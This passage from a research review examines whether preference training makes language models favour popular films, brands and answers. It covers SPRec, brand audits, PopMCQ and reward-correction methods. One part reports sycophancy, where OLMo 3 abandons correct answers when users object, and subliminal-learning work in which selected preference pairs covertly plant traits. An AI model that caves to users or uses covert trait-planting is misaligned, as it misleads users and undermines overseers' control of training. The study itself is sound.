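Developers can also train a language model to recommend items, using a user's history as the prompt and a film or book title as the answer. In *SPRec*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this set-up for the closest direct test of whether preference training amplifies popularity bias. They trained a small model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on records from the film-rating site MovieLens and the book-rating site Goodreads. In SFT, the model learned to name items users had chosen. In DPO, each pair combined an item a user had chosen with a random item as the rejected answer.

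To isolate the effect of popularity, the researchers gave the model no information about the user. They sorted 100 items into five groups by popularity and recorded how often the model recommended items from each group. After SFT, the model recommended items from the most popular group slightly more often than the others. After DPO, almost all its recommendations came from that group.

Gao and colleagues also prove what the best policy is when DPO uses this kind of data:

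π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × ( p(y|x) / q(y|x) )^(1/β)

Here p is an item's share of the chosen answers, and q is its share of the rejected ones. In the proof, item A beats item B in proportion to p(A) × q(B) and loses to it in proportion to p(B) × q(A). The ratio of these is the odds that A wins, so under the Bradley-Terry model the reward that best fits the data is log(p/q), plus a constant. Inserting this reward into the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives the formula.

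If the rejected items are drawn uniformly, q is the same for every item and only popularity matters. When one item is twice as popular as another, DPO then multiplies its odds over the other by 4 at β = 0.5 and by 1,024 at β = 0.1. If SFT has matched the records exactly, the model already names the popular item twice as often as the other, so after DPO at β = 0.1 it would name it 2,048 times as often.

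The formula resembles the one for pooled opinions, in which p was the share of raters who preferred an answer, but no user in these records compared the two items. A user who chose *Groundhog Day* may never have heard of the random film paired with it. The reward for popularity comes entirely from how the developers built the pairs. If they had drawn the rejected items in proportion to popularity, p/q would be the same for every item and DPO would leave the starting model's proportions unchanged.

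The effect was much weaker when the model was given what each user had watched, read, played or bought. The table shows what share of the model's output across 1,000 test cases went to the three items it recommended most often. DMPO and SDPO are versions of DPO that use several random rejected items for each chosen one.

| Dataset | SFT | DMPO | SDPO | SPRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 25.6% | 25.6% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
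| Goodreads (books) | 31.7% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 21.7% |
| Steam (games) | 39.1% | 29.9% | 35.1% | 25.6% |
| Amazon (CDs and vinyl) | 26.0% | 17.4% | 21.2% | 16.7% |

DPO barely changed the concentration for films and books, and lowered it for games and music. This is consistent with the theorem because p depends on the prompt. For a user who has watched only Soviet dramas, *Groundhog Day* may not be the most likely next film. The theorem also describes the best possible policy, which training on about 4,000 examples may not reach. The table measures concentration rather than popularity, so a model that kept recommending the same three obscure items would also count as concentrated. Even so, these results are evidence that DPO doesn't always concentrate recommendations. Strong amplification appeared when the model knew nothing about the user, in which case the most popular item is also the best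 single guess.

Gao and colleagues' method, SPRec, uses the model's own recommendations as the rejected items. An item the model recommends too often is therefore rejected often, and training makes the model recommend it less. By the theorem, this process can settle only when the model recommends each item as often as it appears in the records. SPRec can therefore remove the popularity bias that DPO adds, but not the bias already in the records. It found the user's actual next item slightly more often than SFT alone on all four datasets, but on most of them the difference could be due to chance.

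### Language models without special training

A general chatbot can recommend films without any training on a service's records. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel, 2024) found that such a chatbot was usually no more biased toward famous films than an ordinary recommender, even though its training data includes a great deal of text about those films.

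The researchers gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic a list of films that a MovieLens user had watched and asked for ten more. They measured popularity bias by taking the logarithm of each film's number of ratings, then subtracting the average for the films the user had watched from the average for the recommended films. A score of zero means the recommendations were as popular as the user's choices. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means they were typically twice as popular. The hit rate measures how well the ten recommendations matched films that the user had watched but the researchers had left out of the list.

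| Recommender | Popularity bias | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular films for everyone | 1.46 | 1.4% |
| Collaborative filtering, similar films | 0.96 | 28.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 6.7% |
| Collaborative filtering, similar users | 0.63 | 41.1% |
| Claude 1 | 0.57 | 5.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 8.1% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.38 | 5.4% |
| Random films | −4.02 | 0.1% |

Collaborative filtering, the standard approach, relies on patterns across many users' ratings. Three of the four language models had less popularity bias than either version of it, but all four were far less accurate, and poor recommendations can lower the bias score. Random films score −4.02, so replacing 5% of the better collaborative filter's recommendations with random ones would cut its score from 0.63 to 0.40, about the same as GPT-4's. The language models weren't choosing at random, but a low score could come from either a good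 sense of a user's taste or a few odd choices.

The measurement may also overstate the language models' bias. About one recommendation in ten was unusable. Some of these were probably real films missing from the dataset, and such films are likely to be obscure.

When Lichtenberg and colleagues asked GPT-4 for niche films, its popularity-bias score fell from 0.39 to −0.97, but its hit rate also fell, from 8.1% to 0.5%. Asking it to match the popularity of the user's own films lowered the score only slightly, to 0.34. GPT-4 could distinguish famous films from obscure ones, but was much less able to predict how famous a film a particular user would want.

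These results are only weak evidence that preference training doesn't amplify popularity bias. All four models had already been through such training, and the researchers didn't test versions from before it, so the results can't show whether the training raised or lowered the bias. The models are also from 2023 or earlier. How often newer chatbots name leading brands is a separate question, because people often ask for a product without giving any history of their tastes.

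### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

In chatbot training, unlike in SPRec's test, a judge usually reads both answers and rejects one. Suppose a model names *Groundhog Day* in 90% of its answers and *Mirror for a Hero* in the other 10%, and raters who don't care about fame compare random pairs of these answers. *Groundhog Day* makes up 90% of both the winners and the losers. The ratio p/q is therefore 1 for both films, and DPO leaves the model's proportions unchanged. If the developers had instead paired the same winners with losers split evenly between the films, the ratio for *Groundhog Day* would be nine times the ratio for *Mirror for a Hero*. At β = 0.1, the odds of the model naming *Groundhog Day* would rise by a factor of more than three billion.

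When raters compare answers directly, a common answer earns a higher reward only if it wins more often than it loses. This is a strong reason not to assume that chatbots have the same popularity bias as recommenders.

Some preference data lacks this protection, including the OLMo 3 pairs in which the stronger model's answer won automatically. If the stronger model named *Groundhog Day* 60% of the time and the weaker one 50%, the theorem implies that training would multiply the film's odds by about 58 at β = 0.1, even if the answers were equally good. If the weaker model named the film more often, training would lower its odds instead. A thumbs-up on a single answer is also closer to a recommender's records than to a comparison, since the user never sees the alternative.

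The comparison with recommenders holds better for what raters see, since the model in training often writes the answers they compare. If it names *Mirror for a Hero* in 1% of its answers, only about 20 of every 1,000 pairs will include the film. With so few comparisons, answers that name the film could lose more often than they win by bad luck alone. Training would then make the model name it less, leaving even fewer chances to correct the mistake in the next round. *Groundhog Day* would appear in so many pairs that luck would largely even out.

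This loop could remove rare answers even if raters had no bias, but that is a prediction from how the data is collected, which these recommender studies did not test. Developers are better placed than film services to study it, because they control the sampling and can count how often each film comes up. However, weighting can't recover an answer that the model never generates.

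## Do trained models favour well-known names?

Four studies from 2026 tested trained models for a preference for well-known names, and their main results conflict. Chu and Hou (2026) found in *Incumbent Advantage* that models always recommended a real brand over invented ones with the same specifications. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* little link between a brand's popularity and how often models recommend it. Parikh (2026) found in *How Language Models Learn Taste* that models usually pick something other than the market leader. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* reports that models prefer famous wrong answers to less famous right ones.

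Much of the conflict comes from what the famous name was up against and how the researchers measured fame.

| Study | The famous name competed with | Measure of fame |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and Hou | Invented brands listed beside it | Whether the brand exists and the models know it |
| Malthouse and colleagues | Any brand the model could think of | A brand-research score, plus searches, news and other signals |
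| *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* | The correct answer to a factual question | Wikipedia page views |
| Parikh | Any brand the model could think of | Which brand models give when asked to name one |

### Famous, or merely real?

Chu and Hou gave three models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) lists of ten skincare products and asked for one recommendation. One product on each list came from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names, such as "AquaVita Rejuvenate". All ten had the same active ingredients, price, rating and number of reviews. A model choosing at random would pick the real brand about 10% of the time, but the three picked it in all 670 trials. They also picked the real brand in all 213 trials of a repeat test that used Anker cables and Duracell batteries.

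Chu and Hou then had the models choose between one real and one invented skincare brand. When the specifications were equal, the models chose the invented brand about 4–6% of the time. When its rating was a tenth of a star higher, they chose it 64% of the time. By drawing a straight line between these results, Chu and Hou estimate that an advantage of 0.075 stars would make the models equally likely to choose either brand. That estimate pools three models that responded very differently. At a tenth of a star, GPT-4o-mini chose the invented brand 92% of the time and Gemini 83%, but Claude only 22%. With larger rating advantages, Claude's rate levelled off at 42.5%, still below even odds.

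The 0.075-star figure is also a poor measure of how much quality the models would give up for a famous name. If they were trading fame against ratings, a larger rating advantage should have made the invented brand win more often, but its share stayed at about 75–77% however large the advantage became. The models seem to look for any difference in the specifications and fall back on the name when they find none. With a made-up claim about a clinical trial, the invented brand won 73% of the time, almost as often as with a better rating. When all nine invented brands on a list made such a claim, it no longer set any of them apart, and the real brand won 94% of the time.

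This tiebreaker may have little to do with fame. Chu and Hou had removed any invented name that a model seemed to have information about, so the models were choosing between one familiar product and nine unfamiliar ones. The recognition heuristic applies to people in the same situation, and preferring the familiar product is sensible because an unfamiliar one may not exist.

Chu and Hou reply that real distrust of unknown names would take more than a fraction of a star to overcome. But mild distrust would also act as a tiebreaker. They also point out that invented brands rated a tenth of a star higher won 43% of the time against Anker cables and 67% against Duracell batteries. General distrust of unknown names should have had the same effect in both cases. This argument is better, though cables and batteries differ in other ways too.

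One result suggests that a brand doesn't need to be prominent to win. When the researchers asked the models in Chinese for their top five sunscreen brands, EltaMD appeared in at most 20% of the lists, but it still beat the invented sunscreens in every Chinese trial.

None of Chu and Hou's conditions compared a famous real brand with an obscure real one, so they can't show whether models favour famous brands. Some earlier audits they cite come closer. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that models favoured global brands of shoes and clothing over local ones, and Chen and colleagues found that American models favoured American brands. But global brands may also be better or easier to buy, so these results don't isolate the effect of fame either.

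### Which real brands do models recommend?

Malthouse and colleagues let six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic choose from all the brands on the market. They told each model, "I am looking for a cordless drill", and asked for up to five brands. They did the same for hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food and boat cruises, with web search turned off. They repeated each request 40 times per model, which produced 1,200 lists. In each list, a brand scored 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, or 0 if it was left out. Its prominence score was the average over all lists.

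Many established brands never appeared, including L.L.Bean jackets, Black+Decker drills and Philips coffee makers. The researchers compared prominence with salience, the research firm Kantar's score for how readily a brand comes to mind, and found little systematic relationship in four of the five categories. The relationship was clearest for cruises, where the two most salient lines, Carnival and Royal Caribbean, both ranked high. But Viking also did well with less than half their salience, and Disney almost never appeared, though it is far more salient than Viking. For drills and jackets, models leaned toward premium brands such as DeWalt and Patagonia.

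Salience scores exist mainly for leading brands, so this comparison can show whether models prefer the most famous brands to other famous ones, but not whether they prefer famous brands to obscure ones. The lists suggest they might, since every list of drills included DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi, all large manufacturers.

Other measures of fame gave a different result. Across 82 brands, prominence correlated at 0.63 with how often people searched for the brand on Google. It also rose with online conversation, news coverage, advertising and Wikipedia page views. Malthouse and colleagues treat these as signs of visibility, which they distinguish from popularity, but a brand that many people search for is well known in the ordinary sense. People may also search more for good brands, and the study didn't measure quality, so it can't show whether the models favour brands for being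 well known or for being good.

The models could name the missing brands when prompted differently. When the prompts described a shopper's needs, the drill brand Craftsman went from appearing in 0% of lists to 35%, and L.L.Bean from 0% to 5%. When the prompts borrowed language from the brands' own marketing, Craftsman appeared in 81% of lists and L.L.Bean in 89%.

### When the famous answer is wrong

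Factual questions have one right answer, so a test can use them to hold answer quality fixed. PopMCQ, the benchmark in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, keeps each question and its correct answer the same and changes only the three wrong options. It uses Wikipedia page views to measure how famous each option is.

When every wrong option is more famous than the right one, the test design mostly explains the strong negative correlation described earlier between choosing a popular option and being correct. Even a model that chose at random would show it. The design also explains why, on questions whose answers the models had shown they knew, 99.8% of errors went to a more popular option, since every wrong option was more popular than the right one.

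Accuracy is a better guide to whether models favour famous names, because models that do should make more mistakes when the wrong options are famous. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 874 questions from one of the four datasets.

| Model | Random wrong options | All wrong options more famous | Correct answer most famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
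| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2 | 31.1 | 30.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |

The small open models did about as well, or slightly better, when every wrong option was famous. Averaged over 22 open models and all four datasets, accuracy was 42.5% with random wrong options, 43.8% with famous ones and 43.3% when the correct answer was the most famous. But accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points for the stronger commercial models with famous wrong options, and by 5.6 points for OpenAI's o1-mini. These drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

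Fame could still influence the small models without lowering their scores. The researchers suggest that a very famous name is sometimes easy to rule out because it has little to do with the question, which could offset its appeal. However, the famous wrong options were slightly more plausible (correlations of about 0.2), which could explain part of the drop in the commercial models' scores. The last column probably understates the benefit of a famous correct answer, because the researchers reused the random wrong options whenever they had fewer than three less famous ones, which may have happened for many questions.

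*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* gives two more arguments that models favour famous options even when they can produce the right answer. First, five open models answered questions without seeing any options. When the questions they got right were asked again with famous wrong options, they chose correctly only 52% of the time. But the study gives no figure for the same questions with random wrong options, so the multiple-choice format itself could have caused the errors. Second, models corrected about 29% of their errors when the right answer became the most famous option. But average accuracy was almost the same in both conditions, so about as many answers must have changed from right to wrong.

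Another condition of the benchmark gives a cleaner comparison. Models chose between one very famous name, two obscure names and "None of the above", which was correct. They chose the famous name 34% of the time, the correct option 11% of the time, and the two obscure names the remaining 55%, or about 27% each. Models therefore rarely rejected all the names, but they were only modestly more likely to choose the famous name than either obscure one.

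The study also concludes that preference training doesn't help, because Mistral 7B and Zephyr, a preference-trained model built from it, have the same correlation of −0.87. As the design produces most of that correlation, the comparison can't show whether training changed anything. A comparison of their accuracy across conditions would be more informative. (The next section covers the correction method that the researchers tested on the benchmark.)

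### Naming a brand and picking one

Parikh studied how models' answers change when the question calls for a judgment. He used several prompts to ask 102 models about 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers. One prompt was "Name a running shoe brand." Another was "Can you recommend a running shoe brand?", followed in the same conversation by "Which one would you pick?" He compared the most common answers across all the models.

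In 26 of the 42 categories, models picked a different brand from the one they gave when asked to name one. For example, they named Nike for running shoes but picked Brooks, named Chrome but picked Firefox, named Google but picked DuckDuckGo, and named Walmart but picked Aldi. An individual model repeated its usual answer 89% of the time when asked to name a brand, but picked that brand only 31% of the time. The models also tended to agree on which brand to pick instead.

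The size of the shift depends on how the question is asked. When Parikh asked for a recommendation in a single step, the most common brand changed in only 16 categories. Asking a model which brand it would pick after it has listed several may lead it to choose a less obvious one.

Market leaders kept a small advantage over the average alternative when the models made recommendations, down from a large one when the task was only to name a brand. The brand a model usually named appeared in 83% of its lists of recommendations. When it did, the model picked it 37% of the time, compared with 30% for a brand drawn from the list at random.

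Parikh describes the picked brands as mostly niche and specialist, but he didn't measure their fame independently. Some, such as the coffee roaster Stumptown, are much less well known than the brand they replaced. Others, including Apple for laptops, Sony for cameras and Hyundai for electric cars, are household names. The result also doesn't show a bias against fame, because the brands differ in quality. A company that specialises in running shoes may be a better recommendation for a runner than the largest sportswear brand.

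Anthropic's models do appear to show plain favouritism towards Claude, recommending it as an AI assistant in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models did so in 15%. This favouritism didn't extend to other products, as Google's models recommended Chrome and Google search less often than their competitors' models did.

### When the pick changes during training

To find where these choices come from, Parikh used three open models whose developer, Ai2, released a version after each stage of training. He gave every version the same list of three brands, started its reply with "I'd pick", and measured how probable each brand was as the next words. The table covers the 26 categories where the pick had differed from the named brand. The first three columns of figures show the picked brand's share of the two brands' combined probability. The last column comes from a separate test in which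 each version wrote out picks from lists that the SFT version had produced.

| Model | Base | After SFT | Change at DPO (90% interval) | Change at DPO in written picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points (16 to 33) | +2 points |
| Tülu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points (6 to 16) | +11 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points (7 to 25) | +15 points |

After SFT, the models gave the two brands close to equal probability, and DPO then shifted all three models toward the brand that the 102 models pick. The final reinforcement learning hardly changed these probabilities. But OLMo 3 7B, which had the largest shift in probability, barely changed its written picks at DPO. They moved by 6 points only at the reinforcement learning stage. DPO is therefore a well-supported source of the change in the other two models and a less certain one in OLMo 3 7B.

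Across all 42 categories, preference training with DPO tended to raise the probability of recommending brands that the base model was less likely to name when asked for one. The correlations are weak, between −0.14 and −0.23, so how likely the base model was to name a brand explains at most about 5% of the variation. They are still evidence against a general shift toward the best-known names, such as Nike and Chrome.

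These results are weaker evidence against the typicality account, in which preference training strengthens answers to which the base model already gives high probability for the same prompt. Pretraining had already linked the less obvious brands to advice. Tülu's base model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 tries, but completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20. DPO may have strengthened the existing link between Firefox and advice. This can't easily explain the whole shift, though, because the model leaned only slightly toward the picked brands just before DPO, and strengthening its existing leanings would also have favoured the market leader wherever the model leaned that way.

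The change extended beyond brands. When Parikh asked OLMo 3 7B to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto rose from 5% in the base model to 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. DPO made similar changes across 23 everyday categories in all three models.

### Did AI judges pass on their taste?

The models can't have learned these picks from many examples. Parikh searched 260,000 preference pairs used for OLMo 3 for answers to recommendation requests. Only three preferred answers and one rejected answer named the picked brand first, while five preferred and five rejected answers named the market leader first. The SFT data had a few more examples, but they favoured the market leader by 43 to 8. The search covered only requests that mentioned a category along with a word such as "recommend" or "best", so it could have missed indirect associations.

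Parikh suspects that the models' brand preferences come from the AI judges that decided which answers were better. He tested this on Tülu 3 because GPT-4o had rated all its preference data. Where GPT-4o and Tülu's base model favoured different brands, DPO moved Tülu's choices 8 points toward the brand GPT-4o favoured (90% interval 2 to 14).

That result fits Parikh's explanation but doesn't establish it. Many models pick the same brands, so a model that moves toward GPT-4o's pick could simply be moving toward the most common one. A sharper test would use only categories where GPT-4o's pick differs from that of most other models. Parikh also had to use the current GPT-4o instead of the 2024 version that rated the data.

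The OLMo 3 models are harder to explain this way. Half of their preference pairs were made without a judge, by always preferring an answer from Qwen3 32B to one from a much smaller model. When Parikh treated Qwen3 32B's favourite brand as the teacher's favourite, DPO moved the two OLMo models by −4 and +3 points, and neither change was distinguishable from zero.

Parikh notes other limits. His questions are short and include no information about the user, unlike many real requests. The three models come from one developer and share much of their training recipe. A fourth model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, moved in the same direction, from 58% in its base version to 79% in its final one, but has no released versions in between. A system that searches the web could also answer differently, though in a small check Claude Opus 5.5 had web search available for all 42 categories and never used it.

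None of this shows what a model would learn about brands from human raters, because AI models supplied the judgments or wrote the answers that were automatically treated as preferred.

### How unrelated comparisons can carry a preference

Research on "subliminal learning" suggests that a judge could pass on a taste for Brooks through comparisons that never mention shoes. In the original experiments, researchers told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. Another model trained on those numbers became more likely to call the owl its favourite animal. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that this didn't work reliably when the two models had different base models.

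A judge's choices carry much less information than written text, because each comparison adds only one bit. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that is enough to pass a judge's preference on to the trained model. A neutral Qwen model wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy acted as judge, and the researchers measured how much the probability it assigned to each sequence rose when its instructions said that it loved cats. They labelled the sequence with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected, then trained the neutral model on these pairs with DPO. They also trained a version with the labels reversed.

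The model trained on the normal labels gave "cat" a higher probability than the one trained on reversed labels on 82% of 50 differently worded questions about favourite animals. The figure was 96% for lions but only 52% for pandas, no better than chance. The effect also depended on reading the judge's internal probabilities. When the same judge stated its choice in text, the figures were 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so any shift in preference was in the opposite direction. GPT-4o also gave its ratings for Tülu in text, and the two models don't share a base model. The experiment therefore shows that labels can transmit a preference, but under conditions quite unlike Tülu's training.

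Ordinary preference data can have hidden effects across model families, too. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with an instruction s, such as one to answer in Spanish, and score each existing pair of answers to a prompt p:

score = [log P(chosen | s, p) − log P(rejected | s, p)] − [log P(chosen | p) − log P(rejected | p)]

The score is positive if the instruction makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The answers don't have to be related to the instruction. Aden-Ali and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring pairs and train another model on them. This model then behaves as if it had received the instruction, and can answer in Spanish even though the original dataset contains no Spanish.

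Their explanation is that nearly every pair correlates slightly with nearly every behaviour. Suppose each pair pushes a model 0.01 units toward or away from some taste. In 10,000 randomly chosen pairs, the pushes mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 1 unit in either direction. If all 10,000 push the same way, the total is 100 units. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the same selection method on an ordinary preference dataset. DPO on the selected pairs strengthened the targeted trait in five different models, four of them unrelated to the model that scored the pairs.

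These researchers chose the pairs deliberately, which no one did for brands in the Tülu or OLMo data. But a judge with consistent preferences might produce a weaker version of the effect if it slightly favoured answers that correlate with those preferences.

The closest parallel comes from OLMo 3 itself. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. For OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. The preference data contained no clear examples of this behaviour, and the preferred answers agreed with the user no more often than the rejected ones.

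The cause seems to be a difference between the models that wrote the answers. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the winning answers in the unjudged half of the data, gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the small model that wrote the losing ones. Training on that half alone produced a rate of 35%, and training on it with the labels reversed produced 0.6%. The AI-judged data accounted for less than half of the overall increase. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of writers, the ratio between the two writers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't help, so the signal appears to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

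This suggests a different explanation for the brand picks. DPO may teach a model whatever sets the model that wrote the preferred answers apart from the one that wrote the rejected answers, including preferences that appear in neither set of answers. If Qwen3 32B favours Brooks more than the small model does, OLMo 3 could learn to favour it too. Parikh's test on OLMo would have missed this because it measured the larger model's favourite brand, not the difference between the two models. Reversing the labels, as Blank and colleagues did, would be a more direct test. If the explanation is right, the model's picks should move back toward the market leaders.

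Sycophancy and brand choice didn't always change together, though. Tülu's official DPO stage slightly lowered the model's tendency to give in to users but shifted its brand choices by 11 points. The judge's taste could still explain this result, as could a general difference between stronger and weaker writers.

### Scholars, places and news outlets

Brands are an unusual kind of name, because people ask chatbots which to buy and companies compete to be recommended. Evidence on other names is thinner and mixed. In the test on scientists described earlier, models were more accurate when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what happened to Claude and Gemini on PopMCQ. However, PopMCQ kept the question fixed and changed the wrong options, while the scientist test compared different questions. The Search Arena figures on news sources show which outlets finished systems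 cite, but not whether preference training changed which ones they cite.

Researchers who extend these audits will also need a measure of fame that suits language models. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to estimate the popularity of people, places, organisations and works of art. The estimates tracked how often each name appeared in the pretraining text more closely than they tracked Wikipedia page views. On PopMCQ, the correlation between page views and the probability a model assigned to each name averaged 0.70 across the 22 open models, but was only 0.51 for the smallest Qwen model. A scholar whose Wikipedia page gets few visits may still be very familiar to a model trained on thousands of papers that cite her. If the model recommended her work, an audit based on page views would count her as obscure.

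Parikh's comparisons of base and trained versions cover brands and everyday things such as sauces, so they don't show whether preference training makes a model favour famous scholars, cities or newspapers more or less.

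## Ways to measure and reduce the bias

Developers can address familiarity bias when people rate answers, when a reward model scores them, when preference training uses those scores, or when someone uses the finished model. Most published methods target a related problem, such as a preference for long answers or a lack of variety, so their results are only indirect evidence about familiarity bias.

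### Changing how people rate

A single overall verdict doesn't show why a rater chose an answer. HelpSteer's separate scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity made it possible to estimate the typicality weight. But separate scores are probably more useful for measuring the bias than for removing it, because a rater's overall impression affects each score. Having different people score different qualities would reduce this problem, but it would mean paying several raters for each answer.

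Telling raters to ignore typicality takes almost no effort. The human judges in Roy and colleagues' study mostly resisted the typical but wrong picture, but they all received this instruction, so the study doesn't show how much it helped. The psychological evidence suggests that vague warnings do little. Language models don't respond much to warnings either. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, a prompt warning about the bias raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. A developer could test the instruction by giving it to a random half of the raters and estimating the typicality weight separately for each half.

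Hiding names should reduce the bias where the name is only a label. Reviewers rejected a paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith about twice as often when they didn't know he had written it. Raters could see the passage that an answer cites without seeing who published it, although they would then lose a useful clue to its reliability. Nobody appears to have tested hiding sources from raters of chatbot answers. Raters of film recommendations have to see the titles, because the titles are the answer.

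Raters who know both films can check both answers, and the recognition heuristic doesn't apply to them. But few people know both *Groundhog Day* and *Mirror for a Hero*, and expertise doesn't fully protect against bias, since Smith's name swayed finance researchers. Giving ordinary raters a search engine and more time would be cheaper than recruiting people who know both films, but it is also untested.

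Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items and rewording others to check whether raters are consistent. They examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 of these to the rater having no real preference and 14 to a preference formed on the spot. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't screen out such raters in advance. Removing them afterwards would raise the average harm rating as well as reduce noise, because the less consistent raters judged requests about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Whether removing them produces a better reward model is an open question.

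Fully checking raters' consistency would be expensive, though Ghafouri and colleagues think repeating a small share of the items could be enough. But a rater who always picks the famous film would pass such a check, because her answers are consistent. To detect her bias, a developer would have to vary how familiar the answers are, as in the name-swapping tests proposed earlier.

### Subtracting typicality from the reward

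If raters' choices contain a bonus for typical text, a developer could estimate the bonus and take it out of the reward:

r_corrected(x, y) = r(x, y) − α × (average log-probability per token of y)

The typicality weight α would be estimated from pairs of responses of equal quality, as in the HelpSteer analysis. It is best to use the reward model's own scores on these pairs, since the model may have learned a stronger or weaker preference for typical responses than the raters had.

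Suppose one description of a film uses stock phrases and has an average log-probability of −1.2, while a fresher one has an average of −1.8. The reward model gives the first a score of 2.0 and the second a score of 1.8.

| α subtracted | Stock phrases | Fresher prose | Chance that the stock answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 55% |
| 0.285 | 2.34 | 2.31 | 51% |
| 0.57 | 2.68 | 2.83 | 46% |

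Subtracting the full HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 reverses the order. But that estimate may reflect better writing as well as familiarity. If half of it reflects real quality, the middle row is correct: the stock answer should win narrowly, and the full correction penalises it for being clear. Adjusting the estimate for HelpSteer's coherence and verbosity ratings would account for some differences in quality, but not for those that nobody rated.

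The correction also raises the scores of nonsensical answers. A garbled answer with an average log-probability of −6 would gain 3.4 points, compared with 0.7 for the stock answer, so the model could learn to produce garbled text during training. A developer could limit the size of the correction or apply it only to answers that pass a quality check.

Too large a correction can even turn the bias around. If α is the real bias and α̂ is the amount subtracted, the exponent that sharpens the starting model's distribution becomes:

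γ = 1 + (α − α̂) / (Lβ)

Here L is the answer's length in tokens and β is the KL coefficient. With an exact estimate, γ is 1 and equally good answers keep their proportions. Suppose instead that raters have no bias and the developer subtracts 0.57 anyway. For five-token jokes at β = 0.1, γ falls to −0.14. The three coffee jokes that started at 50%, 30% and 20% would end at about 31%, 33% and 35%, with the rarest now the most common. (Slocum and colleagues' objective can also weaken the pull of the starting model, without estimating any bias.)

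### Lessons from other reward corrections

Researchers have already published corrections of this kind for length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) fits a regression of score on length for each answer in a large scored set, giving the most weight to answers of similar length. The fitted value estimates how much of the score is associated with length, and subtracting it leaves a calibrated reward. Replacing length with typicality would be simple and would need no new human ratings. But the regression can't distinguish a bias toward long answers from a real advantage of long answers, and it would have the same problem with typicality.

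Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) add that a correction fitted to answers pooled from many prompts may fail when used to choose among answers to one prompt. This matters for typicality because an answer's probability depends heavily on the prompt.

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal activations instead, the numbers it computes before producing a score. To correct for length, they compared activations for short and wordy versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems. The average difference gives a direction p that represents wordiness. They then removed that direction from the activations h for every answer:

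h_corrected = h − (p · h) p

In tests on five reward models, the method reduced the effect of length without a significant loss of accuracy on a standard benchmark. It also reduced a bias against hedging. Before the correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

Some newer reward models in the study had the opposite length bias and too often scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think such curation can overcorrect. Correcting for familiarity could also go too far.

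The method was much less suited to another bias, in which reward models scored text higher or lower depending on how closely it resembled particular language models' writing. Of the biases in the study, this one is the most like a preference for typical text. Fein and colleagues suggest that such features are hard to separate from quality and from one another in preference data, so removing one direction may only redirect the bias.

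Other methods work on features that developers can specify. *BiasReducer* (2026) changes only the final weights of a reward model to reduce the influence of attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for features that a program can count, such as exclamation marks and bold text. Developers could specify typicality, since a base model can calculate it. To specify fame, they would need a popularity score for every name in an answer.

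*RewardExplainer* (2026) retrains the reward model on altered pairs. It keeps the answer that people preferred and rewrites the rejected one to add a feature that the model is suspected of favoring, changing as little else as possible. To reduce a preference for typical text, a developer could rewrite rejected answers in stock phrases. The reward model could then learn to penalize stock phrases even in good answers. Adding stock phrases to the preferred answer in half of the pairs would remove the incentive to do so. Roy and colleagues' training data created a similar incentive for their picture scorer, because the correct picture in every pair was the less typical one. The scorer's agreement with people on individual pairs was low (κ between 0.18 and 0.23, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), although κ is hard to interpret when both choose the correct picture most of the time.

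### Rewarding rare good answers

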